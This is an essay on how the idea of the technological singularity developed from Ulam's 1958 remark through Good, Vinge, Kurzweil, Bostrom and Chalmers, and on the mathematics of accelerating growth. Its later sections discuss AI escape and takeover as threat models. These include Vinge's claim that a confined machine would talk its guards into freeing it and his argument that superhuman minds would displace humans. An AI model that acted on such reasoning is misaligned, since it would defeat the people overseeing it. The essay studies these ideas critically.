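# Superhuman intelligence and a near-term date in the idea of the technological singularity

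## What von Neumann and Ulam said in 1958, and what they did not say

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human life no longer resembles its past. In most accounts today, the change comes from superhuman intelligence, meaning an intellect of any origin that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. Usually, people build a machine that can design better machines, those machines design even better ones, and before long no human can follow what is happening. Most of these accounts also include an arrival date for the singularity or for the intellect behind it, usually within a few decades of the time of writing.

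The idea of the singularity did not at first include superhuman intelligence or a near-term date. The first known use of the word in this sense is in one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary that Stanislaw Ulam published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1958. Ulam had been a friend of von Neumann for 25 years. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded the theory of games and worked on early electronic computers.

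### The sentence and its setting

On page 5 of the obituary, Ulam describes von Neumann's love of gossip, his skill as a chairman and a certain lack of self-confidence. He then turns to his friend's worry about the standing of pure science. Mathematicians judge their work partly by aesthetic criteria, as von Neumann knew, and a later civilisation might not share them. Ulam quotes von Neumann's own words: "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future."

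The 1958 remark is the next sentence. Ulam writes that one conversation was about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which give "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond that point human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue." The paragraph ends there, and Ulam moves on to von Neumann's sense of humour. In this context the remark reads like a second reason why future generations might lose interest in what mathematicians prize, namely that people's whole way of living may have changed, though Ulam does not make the link explicit.

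Ulam closes the quotation marks before the remark begins, so the remark is his summary of a conversation. He does not date the conversation, explicitly name the participants, or say which man introduced the word "singularity". When the AI researcher Toby Walsh quotes the sentence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he adds "with John von Neumann" in square brackets. Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957, so the conversation took place before 1958, the year Ulam's summary was printed.

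An earlier version survives in the papers of the Institute for Advanced Study at Princeton. The letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include a first draft that Ulam sent to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Institute's director, on 30 December 1957, warning that he had written it in haste. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Ulam did change some, but the singularity sentence is the same in the draft and the published version. The wording is therefore Ulam's rather than an editor's, but we don't know how close it is to von Neumann's.

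Ulam commits himself to rather little. "Ever accelerating progress" is a claim of accelerating change, the idea that technological progress as a whole is speeding up, but he gives no rate, curve or cause for it. "Gives the appearance of approaching" is a double hedge, since the approach may be only apparent and approaching a point is not yet reaching it. The qualifier "as we know them" leaves almost everything open, because the present kind of human affairs could end through extinction, a world government, superhuman minds, or some way of living that nobody has thought of. The one strong word is "could", because saying that human affairs "could not continue" is a stronger claim than saying that they might not.

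Ulam mentions no machine intelligence and no date. The omission of machines is informative because he knew what von Neumann had been working on. Three pages later he describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and interest in the nervous system, without returning to the singularity. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to put superhuman intelligence at the centre of the idea, himself took the remark to be about ordinary progress.

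Other writers have read too much into the sentence. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) presents it as something von Neumann himself "had remarked". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says he "forecasted the arrival" of the singularity, though the sentence describes only the appearance of approaching one. EBSCO's reference article *Technological singularity* has him using the term in 1958, a year after his death. Robert Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, notes the same error by a magazine writer. At least one popular reference article lists von Neumann with Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as having defined the singularity by the creation of superintelligence.

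In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) takes the remark from Kurzweil's 2005 book, in an altered form that opens with "The history of technology", and treats it as von Neumann's own statement. He then finds it "quite explicit" in both von Neumann and Kurzweil that the singularity is the moment when the time between notable events drops to zero. Kurzweil did plot such intervals, but Ulam's sentence does not mention them.

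### What "singularity" can mean

Mathematicians call a point a singularity when a function stops behaving well there. In the simplest case, the function becomes infinite. Walsh's example is 1/(1 − t), which equals 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and has no value at t = 1. If t stands for time, the singularity occurs at a specific date.

A function does not have to become infinite at a singularity, though. Donoho points out that in some branches of mathematics a function can have a singularity where it breaks its pattern but stays finite on both sides. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* includes a model in which the population is still finite at the critical moment and only its growth rate becomes infinite.

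An *essential* singularity is a stranger thing. The term belongs to complex analysis, the study of functions of numbers that have a real and an imaginary part. The standard example is e^(1/z) near z = 0:

- From the positive side it explodes. At z = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at z = 0.05 about 485 million.
- From the negative side it dies away. At z = −0.1 it is already below 0.00005.
- Along the imaginary axis it does neither. Its value circles zero at a constant distance of 1, faster and faster.

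A function has no limit, finite or infinite, at an essential singularity. Émile Picard proved that in any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. A mathematician who took the phrase "essential singularity" literally would therefore imagine erratic behaviour near a point rather than a curve climbing smoothly to infinity.

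It is unclear whether Ulam meant "essential singularity" in the mathematical sense. "Essential" is also an everyday word, and "some essential singularity" may just mean "some fundamental break". Donoho reads the phrase as a term from complex analysis and thinks it overdramatises.

There is a hint on the next page, where Ulam writes that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his expectations "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function step by step beyond the region where it is first known, using its behaviour in that region to determine its values further out. The procedure cannot pass through a singularity. It can often go round one in the complex plane, but not on a line, such as time.

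Ulam does not connect the two passages, which concern different topics. Reading them together is an attractive interpretation, in which a singularity in history is the point where von Neumann's way of forecasting fails. Later writers call this a prediction horizon, a point beyond which present methods of forecasting fail. But both phrases may be only casual talk between mathematicians. The similarity between "could not continue" and "continuation" is not good evidence of a link, because the draft that Ulam sent to Oppenheimer already contains the first phrase but has "analytic prolongation" instead of the second.

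The image of the black hole, which many readers now think of first, came a quarter of a century later. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Vinge in 1983 on a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He meant that nobody on this side can see in. In 2025 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of two AI companies, changed the emphasis to irreversibility by talking of the "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. A change can be unpredictable or irreversible without any quantity becoming infinite.

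### Growth with a date in it and growth without

"Ever accelerating" progress can mean two kinds of growth, which differ in what they imply about dates. If some measure of technology doubles every 20 years, its growth is exponential. Each 20-year period adds twice as much as the one before, so progress accelerates forever, yet the measure is finite on every date.

Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, each half as long as the last. The sum 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … is 40, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years.

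| Doublings | Level (start = 1) | Years needed, constant doubling time | Years needed, halving doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 5 | 32 | 100 | 38.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 400 | 39.99996 |

The last column shows hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the finite-time singularity. Here the level after t years is 40/(40 − t), which has the same shape as Walsh's function.

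One equation covers both cases and a slower one besides:

dx/dt = a·x^k

The left side is the speed at which x grows. The constant a scales that speed, and the exponent k determines how strongly it depends on the current level of x. Doubling x multiplies the speed by 2^k.

- With k below 1, growth slows in relative terms and each doubling takes longer than the last. At k = 0 growth is linear, and at k = ½ it follows the square of time.
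- With k equal to 1, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential.
- With k above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio, and x becomes infinite at a finite date.

The date follows from a few lines of algebra. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) solves the equation by separating the variables, which means putting everything with x on one side (x^(−k) dx = a dt) and integrating. Starting from x₀ at time zero, with k different from 1, the result is

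x^(1−k) = x₀^(1−k) − (k − 1)·a·t

If k is above 1, the right side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t* = x₀^(1−k) / ((k − 1)·a), where x becomes infinite. With x₀ = 1, k = 2 and a = 0.025 per year, t* is 40 years, as in the table.

The formula guarantees that there is a date, but that date may be far off. If the first doubling still takes 20 years but k is 1.1 instead of 2, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, and together they take just under 300 years. The date also depends on the starting level. So even someone who knew that technology grew hyperbolically would need good measurements before naming a decade. Whether any real series has grown that way is a separate, empirical question.

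It is unclear from Ulam's words which kind of growth he meant. Exponential growth is already "ever accelerating", but it has no mathematical singularity. Walsh therefore complains that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. Faster-than-exponential growth does not guarantee a singularity either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example dA/dt = A·log A. If A starts at 2, it passes 6 after one unit of time, 160 after two and a million after three, but it remains finite at all times.

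Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists infinite progress among the meanings of the term but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also reports that some growth theorists rule out k above 1 in advance because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, and he seems right, since a hyperbolic model can fit well for a long time and fail only near the end, when some factor the modeller left out takes over. Ord, following physicists, treats a singularity in a model as a useful sign that the model must break down by then and something new must begin. This is fairly close in spirit to the idea that affairs "as we know them" could not continue. But Ulam gives no model, and nothing shows that he or von Neumann had worked one out.

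### Von Neumann's own horizon

Von Neumann (1955) had written his own essay about accelerating technology, *Can We Survive Technology?*, for the June issue of *Fortune*. In it he looks ahead over "the next quarter-century" and refers several times to 1980.

The industrial revolution made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. Von Neumann argues that states, armies and economies used these gains to do bigger things over a wider area, not to do things in less time, because human reaction times, habits and other facts of physiology and psychology fix most time scales. While there was new territory, expansion relieved the tensions that technology produced. But the earth is finite, and "literally and figuratively, we are running out of room." By 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe had become too small to survive as military units, and nuclear weapons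 only brought that development to its climax. He expected deliberate control of the climate within a few decades and thought it would entangle every nation's affairs even more thoroughly.

Von Neumann did not mention a superhuman mind here. He discussed automation with some enthusiasm and described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that carried out millions of preplanned actions per second. He expected industry and government to use them for calculation, process control and planning. In a separate piece, *Defense in Atomic War*, he estimated that the total capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in a decade. He called this astounding, then discussed ballistics. He thought the human qualities of patience, flexibility and intelligence would see humanity through.

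Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow by 1980 "far beyond all earlier patterns", but he added that nobody could say when or how it would end, and he thought it presumptuous to answer firmly whether war would come before then. The year 1980 marks the end of the period he wanted his readers to think about, not a predicted arrival date. Still, he was clearly used to thinking decades ahead, and at times he had worked with a much shorter horizon. Ulam recalls that after the Second World War von Neumann thought a new calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and that he was, fortunately, wrong.

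The 1958 remark may summarize the 1955 essay, but this is a guess, because Ulam does not mention the essay alongside the remark and the conversation is undated. Both involve accelerating technology, arrangements that cannot last, and an outcome that nobody can describe. Donoho supposes that von Neumann was gloomy about Soviet nuclear weapons and his own illness, and the essay partly supports the point about weapons.

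If the guess is right, the difference from later accounts goes beyond the missing reference to machines. Von Neumann's crisis arises because people still react at human speed while the reach of their tools grows. His essay does not consider an intellect that thinks and designs faster than people do, which would remove that fixed human time scale.

### Four ways an element can be central

Calling superhuman intelligence or an early date "central" to the singularity can mean four things, and people who argue about it sometimes answer different questions.

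An element can be part of the *definition*, so that a writer would not call an event a "singularity" without it. It can be the *cause* of the rupture, whatever the rupture consists of. It can be a *forecast*, something the writer expects to happen. Or it can be a *reason for attention now*, something that makes the subject urgent for people alive today.

The idea of a singularity can be separated from superhuman intelligence and a near-term date. One could define the singularity as a break in the growth of technology and name superhuman intelligence as its likely cause, but have no opinion on when it will come. In 2016 Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, so he forecast both elements that the 1958 remark lacks. He still thought a singularity improbable, because he reserved the word for a runaway process in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence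 grows exponentially.

A near-term date can serve as a forecast or as a reason to pay attention. It cannot cause a singularity, and making it part of the definition would oddly mean that the same upheaval counted as a singularity in 2045 but not in 2245. A writer can use a date to draw attention without offering it as a forecast. Von Neumann did this in 1955, when he asked his readers to think hard about the years up to 1980 but declined to say what would happen in them.

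## How superhuman intelligence became the defining element

For 25 years after Ulam's obituary, the word "singularity" and the idea of a superhuman mind developed separately. The idea is older. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in a timeline of early arguments. The timeline dates the first account of how machines might get so far ahead of people to a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

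### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, is famous for a later version of the argument. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then takes four steps:

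1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows almost automatically from the word "all" in the definition. Step 4 also requires that each machine can build one better than itself, not just better than what people would have built, and whether it could is still disputed.

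Good was hopeful about this prospect. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and thought it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. Most of the paper is about a theory of how groups of neurons work together, with which Good promises in his abstract to take some of the magic out of the brain.

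Good never used the word "singularity", as a Gizmodo article about him notes. Nor did he claim in his famous passage that history would break off or become unpredictable.

### Vinge joins the word to the mind

Vernor Vinge connected superhuman intelligence with the singularity. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled realizing at a scientific panel in 1982 that if people ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different. He said he first called this the "technological singularity" at that panel. In January 1983 he wrote about the idea in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

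The *Omni* piece already describes the singularity as a result of superhuman intelligence, as most later accounts do. In it, when people create "intelligences greater than our own", history reaches "a kind of singularity" and the world passes beyond human understanding.

Vinge's idea probably included a superhuman mind from the start, and he seems to have found the 1958 remark ten years later, while looking for precursors. In the 2001 interview, he mentions Ulam's obituary of von Neumann only when discussing the talk that NASA asked him for in 1992 or 1993, for which he had done that research. He may have met Ulam's phrase earlier and forgotten it.

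For a while, other people used the word more loosely. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 magazine story by Marc Stiegler in which a character describes Singularity as a time when change comes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms everyone. The character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", apparently treating the name as two people. This explanation doesn't mention superhuman intelligence and is closer to Ulam's description than to Vinge's.

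In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, his paper for the NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) explicitly distinguishes his idea of the singularity from von Neumann's. He quotes the 1958 remark and notes that von Neumann uses the word "singularity", but says von Neumann appears to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". He adds in parentheses, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity."

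Vinge's word "essence" makes superhuman intelligence sound like part of the definition of the singularity, but near the start of the paper he calls the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the "precise cause" of the coming change. A few pages later he describes "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity", so he names two essences, superhuman intelligence and intellectual runaway. The first could occur without the second, because people might build one superhuman mind that found it very hard to build a better one.

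Vinge later settled on superhuman intelligence as the defining element. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) reduces his view to two claims, that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. His view no longer includes the runaway. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) again names one "essential change", the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

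The 1993 paper exists in several versions, which are easy to mix up. All quotations from it above come from the original symposium text. The *Whole Earth Review* version, from the winter of 1993, and the version Vinge annotated in 2003 both keep these passages with small changes of wording. The 2013 reprint of the annotated version runs the annotations into the old text without marking them, but comparison with the earlier versions shows what he added. He left the sentence about the essence unchanged. His additions include a new argument about software and the distinction between a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control happens within a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff, which lasts decades or perhaps more than a century.

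### Four routes to a superhuman mind

Good wrote about a machine. Vinge's category is wider, and the original 1993 text lists four ways in which a superhuman intelligence might arise:

- **Computers.** Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- **Networks.** A large computer network, together with its users, may "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- **Interfaces.** The link between people and computers may become so intimate that the users reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
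- **Biology.** Scientists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He thought the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. In the 2003 annotations he says that the biological route does too, indirectly.

Only the first item is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called the other approach intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely easier. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human case, and that improving a working mind ought to be easier than first working out what a mind is and then building one from scratch. He suggested entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments and giving developing animal brains access to simulated neural structures. The internet was progressing fastest of everything on his list, and he wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".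 The later versions omit that clause.

Superhuman intelligence is the element Vinge added, and AI is one way of achieving it. The category is so broad that nobody can say exactly where superhuman intelligence begins. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that counted as superhuman, the singularity would have happened by 1993. He must have meant something much more advanced, but he gives no threshold.

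### Faster thought and better thought

Vinge distinguishes weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running faster, from strong superhumanity, which is "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". He admits that it is hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like.

Vinge gives the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. He doubts that a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight, though the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, but some thoughts may be out of reach for a given kind of mind however long it has.

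Vinge took weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs much faster, seriously. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. In one week of the guards' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape. But Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence stopped at this model, and that considering strong superhumanity would produce better guesses. Strongly superhuman beings might communicate at bandwidths far above speech or writing. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem. He thought our notions of good and evil might not fit such beings, because those notions assume separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

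Vinge's texts contain three reasons for considering superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity, though he never sets them out as formal arguments. They rely on different properties of the superhuman mind.

### The argument from speed

1. Technology advances only as fast as somebody can think of changes, work out what they would do, and choose among them.
2. So far human brains have done nearly all of this work, and their speed hardly changes.
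3. A superhuman mind would do the work much faster.
4. So once such a mind drives progress, progress will become much faster than human brains could make it.

Vinge supports this with a comparison from evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation on living creatures, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". People can run a "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be as big a step as the one from animals to humans. Vinge then makes Good's point that the faster progress could include creating still more intelligent minds in even less time.

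Vinge's argument fills a gap in the 1958 remark, which describes progress as "ever accelerating." If people have to do all the thinking, progress can't keep accelerating once it reaches the speed of human thought. Von Neumann's 1955 essay took the human pace as fixed. Vinge removes that limit by introducing superhuman intelligence, and even weak superhumanity is enough to remove it.

Step 1 is open to doubt, because thinking is only part of invention. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea, which Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One commentator, the philosopher Max More, pointed out that even a superfast human intelligence would have to run experiments, wait for the results, and cooperate with slower minds. Progress could still speed up, as the argument concludes, but More's objection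 leaves open by how much and whether the process would run away.

### The argument from prediction

1. To foresee what someone will do, we need at least a rough understanding of what they want and what they could think of.
2. Minds far beyond ours would want and think of things that we cannot understand.
3. After the transition, those minds would make the decisions that shape history.
4. So we cannot foresee history beyond the transition.

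The idea of a prediction horizon seems to owe a lot to Vinge's work as a science fiction writer. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do, and Vinge reports that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". In the *Omni* piece, he says that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. His novel *Across Realtime* uses the same idea. As the Long Now Foundation describes it, some characters spend a period sealed off from time, then come out to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared and have to work out what happened.

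Vinge said in the 2001 interview that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable situation. They differed on the reason, which for Vinge was that the "creative impetus would not be from us". Elon University quotes him making a stronger claim, that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable".

The best reply is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 1998 discussion. He noted that unpredictability is a much stronger claim than ignorance, because it means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible. Anyone who believed that would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature, because it "tend[s] to create a mental block".

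He then made some predictions. Superintelligent beings would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many of them competed, economic reasoning would describe some of their behaviour. His most interesting proposal is about values:

- People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
- A superintelligence with advanced technology would have great power to make the world match its values.
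- So a short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time gives a short list of possible futures, and the world will probably settle into one of them.

Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. He conceded that knowing the track might not tell us much. Even if we knew a superintelligence wanted to maximize pleasure in the universe, we might be unable to compute what such a universe would look like or imagine living in it. But we can often predict what someone will do without knowing what it is like to be them.

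Bostrom acknowledged a weakness in the track hypothesis, which is that it assumes the builders make no serious mistake and the superintelligence ends up with the values they intended. If they do make one, the list of likely values is not much use. His other predictions do not depend on this assumption. Neither does the physicist Michael Nielsen's argument, in the same discussion, that prediction only requires not giving every possible future the same probability, and that the laws of physics already exclude some futures, such as those with signals faster than light.

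Hanson disputed step 2. A goldfish can't understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and have sciences of mind, so the gap between us and a better mind may be nothing like the gap between a goldfish and us. Vinge's own work seems to support this, since his remarks about bandwidth and merging selves use present-day ideas about computing to make predictions about minds beyond the wall.

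Vinge softened his position. Hanson (1998) reported that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later, in a message that Michael Lorrey quoted, Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

That criticism is a little unfair, but it does identify what the weaker claim loses. If the future after the transition is only harder to understand, the horizon is a matter of degree, and ordinary technical progress also makes the future harder to understand. The argument still gives a reason to expect an unusually large drop in foresight when minds better than ours arrive, but it no longer shows that only such minds could cause one. It also depends on strong superhumanity, because a human mind that runs fast still has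 human wants and ideas.

### The argument from displacement

1. Human affairs as we know them depend on humans being the most capable agents on Earth.
2. A superhuman intelligence would be more capable than any human.
3. More capable agents do not remain the tools of less capable ones.
4. So human affairs as we know them would end.

Vinge uses this argument against Good, who he thinks captured the runaway growth of machine intelligence but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. He argues that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person. This argument is the closest of the three to Ulam's wording, in which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". It does not require rapid progress. It also does not require the new minds to be mysterious, since we might understand what they were doing and still be unable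 to stop them.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Vinge defends against two proposals by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler had suggested confining superhuman devices or running them under strict rules, so that people could use their results safely. Vinge replies that a confined, fast-thinking machine would eventually offer its guards "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He also thinks that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition among people would favour the more dangerous model.

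Nielsen objected in 1998 that capability and dominance are different things. "Feynman never ran for President", he wrote, and very intelligent beings may not want to run everything or be able to. Humans and bacteria can both reasonably be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. Superintelligent machines might likewise fill a niche that people care little about, leaving large parts of human life much as before.

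This objection is stronger against "would end" than against "might well end". Nielsen's scenario requires every sufficiently powerful superhuman mind to stay out of human affairs or be kept out, whereas a single one that interferes may be enough to displace humans. Vinge relies on competition to produce such a mind. People can sometimes check competition, but he did not think they would. He wrote that even if every government feared the outcome, progress towards it would continue, because whoever held back would hand the advantage to someone else.

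### A world without superhuman minds

Vinge also argued the point by asking what the future would look like if nobody ever created a superhuman mind. His short answer was that "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also described at greater length a scenario in which the singularity fails to happen.

Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of a brain. Closing a gap that large would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years at two years per doubling. Vinge did not expect hardware to keep improving at that rate for so long in that case. Each generation of hardware needs more complicated design work, so engineers would eventually have to automate the design, which they could not do without intelligent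 machines. Hardware performance would therefore begin to level off in the early 2000s.

People would still have extremely powerful equipment. Digital signal processing might become so good that it seemed analog, but nothing would ever wake up. Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and "it would also be an end of progress". He took the picture from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted such an end. Stent himself wrote that the development of transhuman intelligence would invalidate his forecast.

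In the 2003 annotations Vinge says that he had missed the best argument against a singularity. The hardware might arrive and people might still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman, because software projects become unmanageable as they grow. He put this as a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

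E = c·log H

Under Moore's law, computing power H doubles roughly every 18 months to two years, but each doubling adds only a fixed amount, c·log 2, to E. If hardware improves a thousandfold, from a million units to a billion, its base-10 logarithm rises from 6 to 9, and software gets only 50 per cent better. Exponential progress in machines therefore produces only linear progress in what people can do with them. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) pictures programmers in such a world choosing between software archaeology and reinventing the wheel. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* is set thousands of years after hardware and software reach this equilibrium.

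These scenarios explain why Vinge would not call von Neumann's accelerating progress a singularity. He expected acceleration by human effort alone to run out, leaving people rich in gadgets but recognisably the same. Hanson saw no reason for individual limits to halt progress, because groups already understand things that no single member understands and manage systems too complex for any one person. Hanson seems right that individual limits need not halt progress. But Vinge's emphasis on superhuman minds does not depend on a halt, because steady progress at a pace people can sustain would also lack the break he was describing.

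### Merging, and the narrowing to machines

Ray Kurzweil focused on one of the four routes to superhuman intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expects people to add nonbiological parts to their own brains. The biological part stays much as it is while the added part improves along with computer technology, so in time nearly all of a person's thinking takes place in the added part. Superhuman intelligence remains essential to his account, but he maintains that the people who gain it are still human.

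If people themselves become the superhuman minds, the argument from displacement weakens because nobody takes over from humanity, although anyone who declines enhancement may still be displaced, as Vinge feared everyone would be. The argument from prediction also weakens, and Kurzweil thinks we can have meaningful insight into life after the singularity. In 1998 Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would regard the event "more properly as a horizon", something that recedes as one approaches. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected the change to be as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, too large for an ordinary human mind to adjust to.

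The two men differ mainly in how comforting they find the merger. Vinge thought the best we could ask for was that humans become their own successors. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building AI, but he concluded that it did not. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" that inherited millions of years of evolved aggression, while a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He also wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown for thousands of years could have with the person it began as.

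While Kurzweil was writing about humans merging with machines, common usage was moving towards machines alone. Bostrom (2005) records this shift in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. He writes that von Neumann "seemingly alludes" to the singularity hypothesis, which holds that accelerating technical change will lead to "some kind of discontinuity". But "nowadays", he writes, it often refers to a more specific prediction, that self-improving artificial intelligence will bring radical changes within a very short time. He credits Good, who never used the word "singularity", with the first clear statement of this prediction in 1965.

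The philosopher David Chalmers later treated "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms. In *The Singularity*, he opens his reply to critics by defining "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)" as a rapid increase to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

Neither Bostrom nor Chalmers explains why the meaning narrowed. One likely reason is that Good's loop is easiest to see with machines. A machine that designs machines can produce a successor that starts designing the next one at once, whereas a person with an improved brain must wait for surgery, manufacturing or a new generation of children. As early as 1993, Vinge noticed that people who spoke of creating superhuman beings were "usually imagining an AI project".

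The narrower meaning that Bostrom describes excludes cases that Vinge would have counted as a singularity. One such case is a soft takeoff through interfaces, in which people slowly join their minds to computers over a century and end up far more intelligent than anyone alive today.

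## Does superhuman intelligence produce a runaway?

A superhuman machine could arrive without producing the runaway that Vinge expected. The runaway depends on whether the machines it designs, and the machines those design, keep getting better quickly enough. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers was more careful, and in 2010 he broke the argument into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see which premise to deny.

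### The argument in steps

Put together from Good and Chalmers, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human.
2. A machine more intelligent than its designers can design a better machine than they could.
3. Each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, so the steps do not shrink.
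4. Nothing stops the machines, or the people in charge of them, from using that ability.
5. So each machine will build a better one, until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers begins with a machine that is only slightly more intelligent than humans, whereas Good began with one that far surpasses everyone. This makes premise 1 easier to accept but makes the argument depend more on the later steps. Chalmers defends the premise partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. They also need a method that they can keep improving. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level minds, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks that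 machine learning and artificial evolution would leave room for improvement.

Premise 4 concerns what Chalmers calls defeaters, which are anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Examples are a nuclear war, a ban, an energy shortage, or a machine that decides a successor is not in its interests. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. A single machine that badly wanted to build a better one might overcome everybody else's reluctance, but only if it came first, because other machines might already be able to hold it back. He once discussed with cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government would try to prevent such machines. The consensus was that it would not, for fear that another country would build them first.

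The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If it holds, the rest follows by mathematical induction. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers builds one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than 100. The thesis does not have to hold forever, and Chalmers suggests that about a hundred steps might be enough.

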